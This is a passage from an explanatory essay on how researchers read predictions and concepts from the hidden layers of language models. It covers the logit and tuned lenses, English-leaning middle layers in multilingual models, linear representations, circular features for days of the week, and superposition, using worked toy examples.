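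The tuned lens fixed most of these problems. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, it predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth, with much less bias, and it worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Its predictions generally improved from layer to layer and converged on the final output. Maps trained on one layer also worked on nearby layers, with a modest loss of accuracy that grew with distance. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B worked without retraining on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it.

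Two further experiments tested whether the lens relies on the same parts of the vector as the model does. In the first, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affect the tuned lens's output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. They erased each direction by replacing the vector's component along it with the average value, then measured how much the lens's output and the model's output changed. The two effects were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.89), and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

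The other experiment tested whether changing the hidden vector affects the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. At each layer of Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most important directions and replaced the vector's components along them with components from a different text. They then checked whether a change that made the lens favour "dog", for example, also made the model favour "dog". The agreement was better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

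### Finding a prediction or computing one

A trained map could match the model's final output without finding that prediction in the vector. Suppose the third number in the extended toy model records whether the text is about the Eiffel Tower, and layer 2 looks up the city by adding (2, 0, 0) when the third number is 1. After layer 1 the vector is (0, 1, 1). The unembedding matrix ignores the third number, so the logit lens gives "Rome". But a tuned lens can learn the matrix that adds twice the third number to the first, which produces (2, 1, 1) and puts "Paris" on top. The lens has then looked up the city before any part of the model has, because it was trained to match the final output using any affine map.

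Steady improvement with depth doesn't show whether middle-layer vectors are early versions of the prediction either. An image classifier typically detects lines first, then curves, then eyes, then faces. Linear readouts trained on each layer to predict the final class would also improve with depth, because faces are more useful than lines for predicting the class. That wouldn't mean the layer that detects lines holds a rough guess at "dog".

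The causal tests answer part of this objection. They are evidence against the lens relying on an incidental cue that the model never uses, because erasing such a cue would change the lens's output but not the model's. In the toy case, however, erasing the third number removes "Paris" from both outputs. Replacing it with the value from a text about the Colosseum would move both towards "Rome", if layer 2 also links that landmark to its city. The third number passes both tests even though it records that the text is about the Eiffel Tower and does not predict a city. The tests therefore support only the claim that the lens draws on information the model uses to build its prediction.

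The transfer results are better evidence that middle-layer vectors are early versions of the prediction, because a map that works on several layers suggests that those layers encode the prediction in a common form. But transferring a map still caused some loss, which grew with the distance between layers. This fits a prediction that keeps the same form over a few neighbouring layers, but gives much less support to one that keeps it from the bottom of the network to the top.

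The objection is strongest near the input. A trained map between the embedding and the unembedding matrix is essentially a transformer with no layers, so it can learn to predict "York" after "New" without using the model's layers. Some of what a tuned lens recovers from the first layer may therefore be word-pair statistics that the lens itself has learned.

Premise 2 as stated holds either way, because it requires only a linear conversion. But "conversion" then includes looking up a city, and a vector that still needs that lookup isn't a draft in the ordinary sense.

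### An English word on the way to a Chinese one

The logit lens and the tuned lens can give different results for the same vector, most clearly when a model works in a language other than English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave the Llama-2 models prompts with one obvious next word. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" with the Chinese left blank. The right answer, "花", and its English equivalent, "flower", are each a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary, so the researchers could read the probability of each word directly from the logit lens at every layer.

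In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle, then declined while that of "花" slowly grew, overtook it and rose steeply over the last five layers. The pattern was the same for all three model sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. It also appeared in German, French and Russian. It was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and when it repeated Chinese words, the probabilities of the English and Chinese versions rose together.

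For the 70-billion-parameter model, Wendler and colleagues also measured what they call token energy, which is how closely the hidden vector lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely those rows line up with one another.

| Layers of Llama-2-70B | Spread of the logit-lens distribution | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, nearly uniform | About 20% | None |
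| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

In the middle row, the lens assigns a high probability to "flower" even though most of the vector still points in directions that have little effect on token scores. A small component is enough to put "flower" first, so a clear readout can come from a small part of the vector.

Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers of Llama-2 represent the concept of a flower in a form that belongs to no language. In their view, this form lies closer to "flower" than to "花" because about 90 percent of the training text was English. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the model translates into English, finds the answer and translates back. Later work mostly supports this. According to the summary in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), Dumas and colleagues replaced middle-layer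 vectors during a run and found concepts that are independent of language but aligned with English. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that English-like representations came first for words that carry meaning in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. They also found that adding vectors to the hidden states steered the models better when the vectors were computed from English text than from the language in use, so the lean towards English affects behaviour and isn't only an accident of the readout.

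Models other than Llama-2 show this to varying degrees. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares several methods of estimating which language the middle layers favour. For a given model and method, the estimates barely change with the subject matter or the set of candidate languages, but how they change from layer to layer can differ substantially between models.

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training would "optimize away" the English stage. The tuned lens learns to turn middle-layer vectors into the model's final answer, so it would tend to report "花" where the logit lens reports "flower". Neither readout is wrong, because the logit lens gives what the model would output if it stopped at that layer, while the tuned lens estimates the final output. That is also why the tuned lens can skip the intermediate steps of a computation. If the vector holds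 a concept, both lenses give only a word associated with it. The strong version of the claim is especially hard to defend here, because at layer 60 the most direct readout gives a word the model won't produce.

### Correct answers that do not reach the output

Sometimes a middle layer seems to hold a better answer than the one the model gives. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5, LLaMA 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3. The models did little better than chance. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", and the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly.

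Linear probes still identified the correct count at the last token of the word, with over 80 percent accuracy at most layers in all the models, on words they had not seen in training. Their accuracy did not depend on whether the model went on to answer correctly. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the number, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B fell below 80 percent, so some of the information was lost between the two positions. The probes were still far more accurate there than the model's own answers.

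Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers suppress the correct count. They used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last feed-forward block, 9 in the final attention heads and 8 in the final feed-forward block. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the change, about 7.5 points, came from the final feed-forward block. They also took the output of one final-layer attention head in Qwen from a run with the original prompt and inserted it into a run with an altered prompt. This made the original answer less likely, as expected if the head suppresses that answer.

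The evidence that the vectors encode the count is stronger than the evidence for suppression. The gap between the wrong and right answers grows whenever the wrong answer gains probability, even if nothing pushes the right answer down. The measurements cover only about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer has to be ahead by the end. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) looked for components dedicated to holding a token down and found none, though he studied ordinary text and other models. He compared pairs of positions that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. In at least 95 percent of pairs, the losing token was still being pushed up, and it lost because the winning token was pushed up more. The correct letter count may lose to the wrong one in the same way.

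Curth and colleagues found a similar gap in stories about families, where the model has to combine a chain of relations ("Juan is Kenneth's…") into one word such as "grandson". From about two thirds of the way up the layers, the logit lens gave high probability to family words in every model, but this probability usually fell again in the last layers. On chains of ten relations in Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens gave the right answer up to half the time at intermediate layers, while the final output was right only a tenth of the time, often because the model printed a blank line to fill in instead. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was wrong for this model. If so, the late layers are setting the form of the text rather than correcting the answer.

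In the letter-counting case, the hidden vector encodes a count that the model needed for predicting the next token, but the prediction doesn't reflect it. A probe can find the count because it can use any direction in the vector space, whereas the unembedding matrix uses only its own fixed directions.

### Stages of depth

If every layer refined the same prediction, all the layers should do roughly the same kind of work. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two in Pythia. After other deletions and swaps, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy without retraining. Swapping generally did less harm than deleting, which suggests that neighbouring middle layers can work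 on each other's inputs and so share most of their coordinates. This doesn't show that the unembedding matrix shares those coordinates.

Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages:

- **Detokenization.** The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention here goes mostly to nearby positions.
- **Feature engineering.** The model works out properties of the text, and probes for facts such as places and dates improve quickly. The logit lens shows very little progress towards the final prediction.
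- **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, many components add votes for particular tokens.
- **Residual sharpening.** The last layers remove leftover content and adjust the distribution.

On this account, only the upper half of the network handles predictions, so the claim holds only in a weaker form, for late vectors. But the finding that little happens earlier comes from the logit lens, which could be missing predictions encoded in other coordinates.

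In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) instead used trained lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They found the strongest directions in each layer's map and measured how much these turned from one layer to the next. The directions became more alike, stayed alike for many layers and then diverged. The researchers used the two points where this trend changed to divide the network into three phases.

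| Phase | Average share of the layers | How often the trained lens ranks the final token first | How often the logit lens does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding | 20% | Rises from 20% to 35% | About 1% |
| Hoisting | 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Convergence | 21% | Rises further | 30–50% |

They conclude that the early layers put several candidate tokens in the vector, the middle layers, which make up most of the model, select one, and the final layers move that candidate into the directions that the unembedding matrix reads. In deeper models the middle phase is longer while the other two hardly change, so the extra layers would mostly be used to choose between candidates.

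The gap between the two lenses is large enough to show that we can't determine from the logit lens alone when a prediction becomes available. It is less certain that the model has "candidates" in the early layers. The evidence is correlational, as Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge, and the objection to trained maps applies here too, since a score of 20 percent at the bottom could partly reflect common word pairs that the lens itself learned. The same group found earlier that a map restricted to between 3 and 10 percent of the vector's dimensions does about as well as a full one, so much of the vector could hold content unrelated to the prediction.

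Gradual refinement is also a poor description of some tasks. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, asked four models multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to rank the answer letters at each layer. For most of the network the ranking was close to random. Then it settled almost at once, usually at the same layer for a given model whatever the subject. These are the results for three of the models on 100 questions of everyday knowledge:

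| Model | Layer where the ranking settles | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The later layers add nothing to accuracy in Qwen, but they add about 16 points in Llama and Granite. However, a model could determine the content of its answer several layers before the jump. The letters "A" to "D" are arbitrary labels, and the logit lens would show only the later step of converting that content into a letter.

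### Working away from the output directions

A middle-layer vector could hold a finished prediction in rotated coordinates, or it could hold information that later layers use to compute the prediction. Oskin (2026) points out in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* that no readout of the vector can distinguish the two, because the vector is the same in both cases. He therefore examined what each layer adds. He trained nine 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2, differing only in their random starting points, and analysed the five that trained successfully.

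For each addition to the residual stream, Oskin computed the token scores it would produce alone and measured their angle to the model's final logits. At 0 degrees, an addition points directly towards the final prediction, and at 90 degrees it moves neither towards nor away from it. The angles for the attention parts stayed between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. Those for the feed-forward parts stayed near 85 degrees until the last four layers, then fell to about 55. Under the logit lens, the final token moved permanently into first place at layer 9.2 on average, and at 39 percent of positions this happened only at the last layer.

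If the last layers only rotated a finished prediction into its final direction, a single rotation should map the vectors at layer 8 onto those at layer 11. The best rotation captured only 38 percent of the change. The vectors also grew 1.74 times as long, and a rotation can't change a vector's length. As a check, Oskin inserted a real rotation between two layers, and the method recovered it completely. So in these models, the last few feed-forward layers add most of the prediction. A tuned lens could still succeed on the same vectors, because a general matrix has more freedom than a rotation and could map the information the later layers use to build the prediction to tokens.

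The coordinates also move between layers. In Oskin's models, the directions that represent particular concepts turned by about 29 degrees from each layer to the next, nearly all together. These models had both residual connections and weight decay, which were supposed to keep the coordinates fixed but seem only to slow the drift.

Oskin argues that a model benefits from keeping its working content out of the output directions, which are the directions the unembedding matrix reads. Attention mixes vectors from different positions, each with its own next token, so predictions carried in those directions would blur together. To test this, he tilted the vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions before attention mixed them. This increased error 64 times as much as a random tilt of the same size. When each position kept its own tilted vector, without mixing, the ratio fell to 1.05.

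He also trained models with a penalty whenever a layer's logit-lens output differed from the final distribution, which in effect forced premise 2 to be true. Stronger penalties made the models worse, and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 0.271 to 0.142. A penalty on the angle alone kept accuracy close to normal, but the models satisfied it in an odd way, with feed-forward layers raising the answer's logit by about 9,100 in total and attention lowering it by about 8,100. A transformer can apparently be trained to hold early versions of the prediction at every layer, but these models didn't do so without a penalty. They are all small, and larger models may organise their layers differently.

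If middle layers use coordinates of their own, one can try to read them without the unembedding matrix and without training a lens. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin does this with a layer-native token table. He takes a set of real texts, puts the same token $t$ at a fixed position $p$ in each of them, runs the model, and averages the vectors that reach the feed-forward block of layer $\ell$ at that position:

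$$\tilde{E}[\ell, t] = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} z^{(\ell)}(c, t),$$

where $C$ is the set of texts and $z^{(\ell)}(c,t)$ here is the block's input vector, not a list of logits. Repeating this for every token gives each layer its own dictionary. Because the entries are averages of vectors from the model's own runs, there is no trained map that could have computed something extra.

The table used to translate vectors into tokens can determine whether an experiment finds a connection between components. Oskin took pairs of components in the middle of the network where one (the writer) was known to feed the other (the reader), and checked whether their associated tokens matched. When he read the writer through the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does, and the reader through its own layer's table, the correlation was −0.02, so this method missed the connection. When he used the reader's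 table for both, the correlation was a modest 0.28, and it beat a random control in 76 percent of cases.

The table also helps explain why input tokens seemed to vanish in the 2020 results. In Oskin's models, the bottom two layers move the current token out of the output directions and into others, where it has little effect on the unembedding matrix's output but later layers can still use it. GPT-2 may well have kept "plasma" in the same way. The table's entries describe the token already at a position, while both lenses predict the next one, so a middle-layer vector can store the current token accurately even when the lenses produce a poor prediction from it.

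## In what sense concepts are represented linearly

Nearly all the readouts described so far are essentially linear, including the tuned lens and the probes that found the letter counts the models failed to output. These simple tools work surprisingly well on networks with dozens of nonlinear layers. But researchers use "linear" for at least five different claims, none of which is about the next token. The success of linear readouts therefore doesn't by itself support the claim about next tokens, even though the model's last step is also linear and might seem able to use any information in linear form.

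### Five claims under one name

| Claim | What it says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Changing a concept, such as male to female, moves the vector the same way whatever else the text is about | The movements agree no better than those between random pairs |
| Probe | A linear probe recovers the concept | Linear probes fail on new texts where nonlinear ones succeed |
| Steering | Adding a fixed vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone | The output stays the same, or unrelated things change too |
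| Replacement | One linear map does the work of the remaining layers for many inputs | The map and the model disagree on new inputs |
| Single input | For one given text, some matrix reproduces the model's output | The matrix gives a different output for that text |

The first three come from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023). One can hold without another. For example, a probe only needs the vectors for "male" and "female" texts to lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and the direction from the "male" vector to the "female" vector can differ from pair to pair. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same point about image models, where a working probe does not guarantee a usable direction for changing the concept.

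The linear representation hypothesis is usually summarized as the claim that networks represent features as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, about all features, from a weak one, about some. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but nothing can refute the weak one because its defenders can always reply that they didn't mean that feature. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and set of texts for every such claim, and whether it concerns what the vector holds or what the model uses.

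How well a linear probe works can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers.

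### A direction for "female"

A toy model with four tokens shows how a concept's direction differs from a token's. The first number in each unembedding row represents royalty and the second sex. After "Long live the", the final vector is (1, −1).

| Token | Row | Logit at (1, −1) | After adding (0, 2) | After adding the "queen" row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| "woman" | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
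| "king" | (3, −1) | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| "queen" | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 12 |

The row for "queen" minus the row for "king" is (0, 2), and so is "woman" minus "man". Adding this difference to the final vector gives "queen" the highest score, and the royal word still scores 2 higher than the common one. Adding the row for "queen" instead produces a tie between "queen" and "king", because most of that row represents royalty, which both words share. The direction for "female" is 72 degrees from the "queen" row and 45 degrees from the "woman" row, and no token's row points in that direction.

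Park and colleagues define such directions in two spaces. The output space contains the unembedding rows, and the context space contains the final hidden vectors. A concept has a direction in the output space if the differences between paired rows, such as "queen" minus "king", are all positive multiples of one vector $\bar\gamma$. It has a direction in the context space if pairs of texts that differ only in that concept, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", have final vectors whose differences are all positive multiples of one vector $\bar\lambda$. They prove that the output direction works as a probe, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are proportional to $\bar\gamma \cdot h$. They also prove that the context direction works for steering.

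In the toy model both directions are (0, 1), but only because of the choice of coordinates, which can change without affecting any prediction. For example, adding the second number of every row to its first turns the rows into (0, −1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (4, 1), and changing the final vector to (1, −2) keeps the predictions the same. "Queen" minus "king" is now (2, 2), but adding that to the final vector makes the output more royal as well as more female. Adding (0, 2) still makes it more female without making it more royal.

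To get from one direction to the other, Park and colleagues define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which concepts that can vary freely of each other are perpendicular. Their estimate of it uses the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, which records how the numbers in the rows vary together across the vocabulary:

$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} b, \qquad \bar\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma.$$

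For the altered toy model,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns (2, 2) into (0, 2), as it should. The estimate assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Other inner products would also satisfy the definition, and Park and colleagues chose this one for convenience.

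"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests whether concepts correspond to directions in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts such as verb endings, country–capital pairs and English–French translations. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words lined up with the average difference of the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. A French–Spanish direction computed from word pairs also separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the male–female direction did not. Adding increasing amounts of the male–female direction after "Long live the" promoted a whole group of words. "Queen" replaced "king" as the top token, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five while "lady", "woman" and "women" entered it.

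The perpendicular angles are weaker evidence than the parallel differences, because almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues note that multiplying by an inverse covariance can also make unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular. Park and colleagues later extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, and tested it on more than 900 concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the geometry in both papers appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't under the theory. The steering results don't depend on these angles alone, since steering changed the model's output.

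### Why training might produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) traces concept directions to next-token training. In its model of language, hidden yes-or-no concepts determine each token. The text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the next word refers to a royal person but not whether that person is male or female, so either "king" or "queen" can follow.

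Their first argument is about odds. Suppose that in every text that leaves sex open, the odds of "queen" against "king" equal the odds of "woman" against "man". A model that has learned these odds satisfies

$$(w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}}) \cdot h = (w_{\text{woman}} - w_{\text{man}}) \cdot h$$

for the final vector $h$ of every such text. The two differences can then disagree only along directions that none of these vectors use. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, shows that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step, does match logit differences to log-odds among the tokens that can follow a text, if the context vectors are fixed.

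The second argument doesn't assume such tidy odds, which are rare in real language. Some texts practically rule out one value of a concept, as "She is the" rules out "king". Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the logits of "king" and "queen" further apart, which keeps increasing the difference between their rows. In problems of this kind, gradient descent is known to converge to the direction that separates the two sorts of text by the widest margin. That direction depends on the texts and is the same for every pair of words, so "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" end up parallel. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified part of the training problem with two fixed context vectors. If the context vectors are trained as well, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the context vectors also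 lines up with the differences between the rows.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In LLaMA-2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of a passage lined up better with the matching word-pair directions than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

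This theory doesn't cover the middle layers. Its context vectors come from a lookup table and go straight to the output, as if the network had no layers in between. Lee and colleagues likewise object that all the theoretical work they review applies only to the final vector.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, start from the architecture instead. The unembedding matrix is linear, and so is the part of an attention head that copies content from one position to another, once the head has decided where to look. Suppose such a component reads a feature by taking the inner product of the hidden vector with some fixed vector $w$. If two texts $c_1$ and $c_2$ give the same reading, then

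$$w \cdot \big(h(c_1) - h(c_2)\big) = 0,$$

so their vectors can differ only in ways that are perpendicular to $w$. The part that the component reads lies along the same line in every text. Saurez and colleagues generalise this to features with several values. A feature with $K$ values needs at most $K - 1$ dimensions, which leaves one direction for a yes-or-no feature.

The argument does apply to middle layers, because attention heads read from them. But it assumes most of its conclusion, because a feature that a component reads linearly already has a fixed place for that component. It doesn't establish which features the model reads this way. Feed-forward blocks apply a nonlinear function to what they read, and the step that computes attention weights multiplies two vectors together. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in that step may not follow the rule.

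In their own experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to do division in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around, here at 97), with a small nonlinear network in place of the unembedding matrix. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden vectors reached only about 20 percent. From some random starting points, the model still arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded too. Training on the prediction task therefore allows linear structure but doesn't require it. The same is true for a middle-layer vector in an ordinary transformer, because the layers above it are also nonlinear.

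Yet linear methods work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agarwal, Navani and Barez that probed and steered models for six properties, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering were both most effective at layer 15. Other studies found similar peaks for sentiment and political perspective. Nobody has explained this pattern. It fits poorly with the idea that linear structure exists for the unembedding matrix to use, because the structure should then be clearest in the final layer.

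### One map for each relation

The replacement claim is more demanding, since a linear map has to do the work of several layers. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested it on facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". They took the hidden vector $s$ at the last token of the subject, "Miles Davis", from a middle layer of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and looked for a map to the final vector $o$ from which the model predicts "trumpet":

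$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r.$$

Each relation $r$ has its own matrix and constant, which were estimated from eight examples by averaging how the final vector responds to small changes in the subject's vector. The factor $\beta$ corrects the method's tendency to underestimate the size of the response.

They tested the map on 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J got right, and counted how often the map gave the same first token as the model on new subjects. For 48 percent of the relations, the map agreed with the model on more than half of the subjects. For the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method they tried agreed more than 6 percent of the time, even though GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly. The relations with the lowest agreement mostly had names of people or companies as answers. There are many such names, so the model may need several nonlinear steps to find the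 right one. When a relation has only two or three possible answers, the map can agree with the model fairly often by chance.

A simpler map that only added a constant did worse, and so did applying the unembedding matrix directly to $s$. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that multiplication without the constant works nearly as well for word forms. Frequency may explain part of the difference between relations. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and others found in 2025 that a relation is more likely to have a linear map the more often its subjects and objects occur together in the training data.

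Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the maps. To make the model output that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they calculated the change to his vector that should produce "guitar", made that change and ran the remaining layers. Edits succeeded more often for relations with more accurate maps (correlation 0.84). But they often worked even where the map's predictions were poor, so a linear approximation can be good enough to change the model's answer without describing how the model normally computes it.

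### One matrix for each input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, makes a claim that sounds stronger than all of these. For a given text, he finds one matrix for each input token such that multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final vector. The relative error is about one in a million with 32-bit numbers. He reports this for six model families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

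The method freezes every nonlinear part at the value it takes on that text. The divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights and the nonlinear factor in each feed-forward block all become constants, leaving only addition and multiplication by constants. For example, freezing the first factor of $y = x \times x$ at $x = 3$ gives $y = 3x$. This correctly gives 9 at $x = 3$, but at $x = 4$ it gives 12 instead of 16.

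Golden says his matrices hold only for the exact input and fail even for nearby inputs, so "locally linear" here means something weaker than the usual sense of a good approximation nearby. The matrices are exact because of how the model's components are built, and they would be exact in an untrained model too, so this is not evidence that the model learned to represent anything linearly. They are still useful for studying a single prediction. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", their strongest output directions corresponded to likely next words such as "most" and to words about bridges and the area around the Golden Gate.

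### Days in a circle

The days of the week are a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each hidden vector as a sum of a few of them. They grouped similar directions and examined the space that each group spanned. The seven days lay in order around a circle in one of these spaces, and the twelve months did in another.

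Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude take two numbers, but they would count as two separate features if they varied independently. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate limits what the other can be. In practice, the days of the week came close to meeting this definition.

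Concepts arranged in a circle are linear in some senses but not in others. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighboring days are about 51 degrees apart. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday then point in directions 154 degrees apart, so adding a single vector can't move every day forward by one. A rotation by 51 degrees can, and a rotation is a linear map. A linear probe can also read the position from two coordinates. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and deny only that one dimension is enough. The result of Saurez and colleagues is also compatible with circles, since it allows up to six dimensions for seven days.

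Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues also concluded that the circle represents time continuously, because phrases about the early or late part of a day moved that day's position on the circle towards the neighbouring day.

That conclusion now looks doubtful. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, prompted Llama-3.1-8B with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 different hours of the day and all seven days of the week. The hour changed the vectors, but 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, the hour moved a day by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved a day about as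 much.

They then steered the vector at the day's name in texts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured which hour the model predicted. Moving the vector along the circle towards the next day had almost no effect. An equally large move along the part of the late-minus-early difference that lies outside the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours, which suggests that the hour, unlike the day, behaves like a direction.

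Gupta and colleagues also found that the model processes points between days differently from the days themselves. They moved a layer-2 vector around the circle in equal steps and observed the effect at layer 28. The layer-28 vector hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Vectors from tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a day's name clustered around the seven days, with none in the gaps. Seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle fit these results better than a continuous ring.

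Researchers have reported other curved arrangements. Lee and colleagues list spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table. They also list a code for token position, in an older kind of network, that depends on the vector's length instead of its direction. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) describes changes of meaning as movements along arcs in models that turn whole texts into vectors. But finding a curve doesn't prove that the model uses it. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that such shapes can come from regularities in the training text, and that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute.

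### More features than dimensions

A hidden vector has a few thousand numbers, while a model presumably keeps track of far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition: the model gives each feature its own direction but lets the directions overlap slightly. In the form that Engels and colleagues restate, the hidden vector is a sum

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, and only a few features are active at once. Their own version replaces some of the single directions with small subspaces, which makes room for circles.

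Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show the cost. Each has an inner product of −0.5 with the others. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a reader that ignores negative values gets the right answer. If the first two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The reader still identifies the right features but underestimates both by half. In general, reading feature 1 gives

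$$v_1 \cdot x = f_1 + \sum_{i \neq 1} f_i \,(v_1 \cdot v_i),$$

and the sum on the right is interference from everything else in the vector.

More dimensions make the overlaps smaller. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small typically have an inner product of about 0.04. With 50 other features active at strength 1, the interference is typically around 0.26, which is tolerable when the signal is 1. With 500 active, it rises to about 0.8, so a single reading is weak evidence of whether a feature is active. Training can arrange directions to overlap less than random ones, but it can't remove all the overlap when there are more features than dimensions.

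The unembedding rows are also crowded, because there are far more tokens than dimensions. Saurez and colleagues argue that tokens must therefore share directions, so that each row is roughly a sum of the directions of the token's features. A token can then score high because the vector contains those features, even if the vector doesn't represent the token separately. Suppose a middle-layer vector at the end of "Catherine the Great was" holds only "royal" and "female", as (1, 1) does in the toy model. The logit lens would give "queen", even if the model goes on to predict "born".

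### What else a linear readout can find

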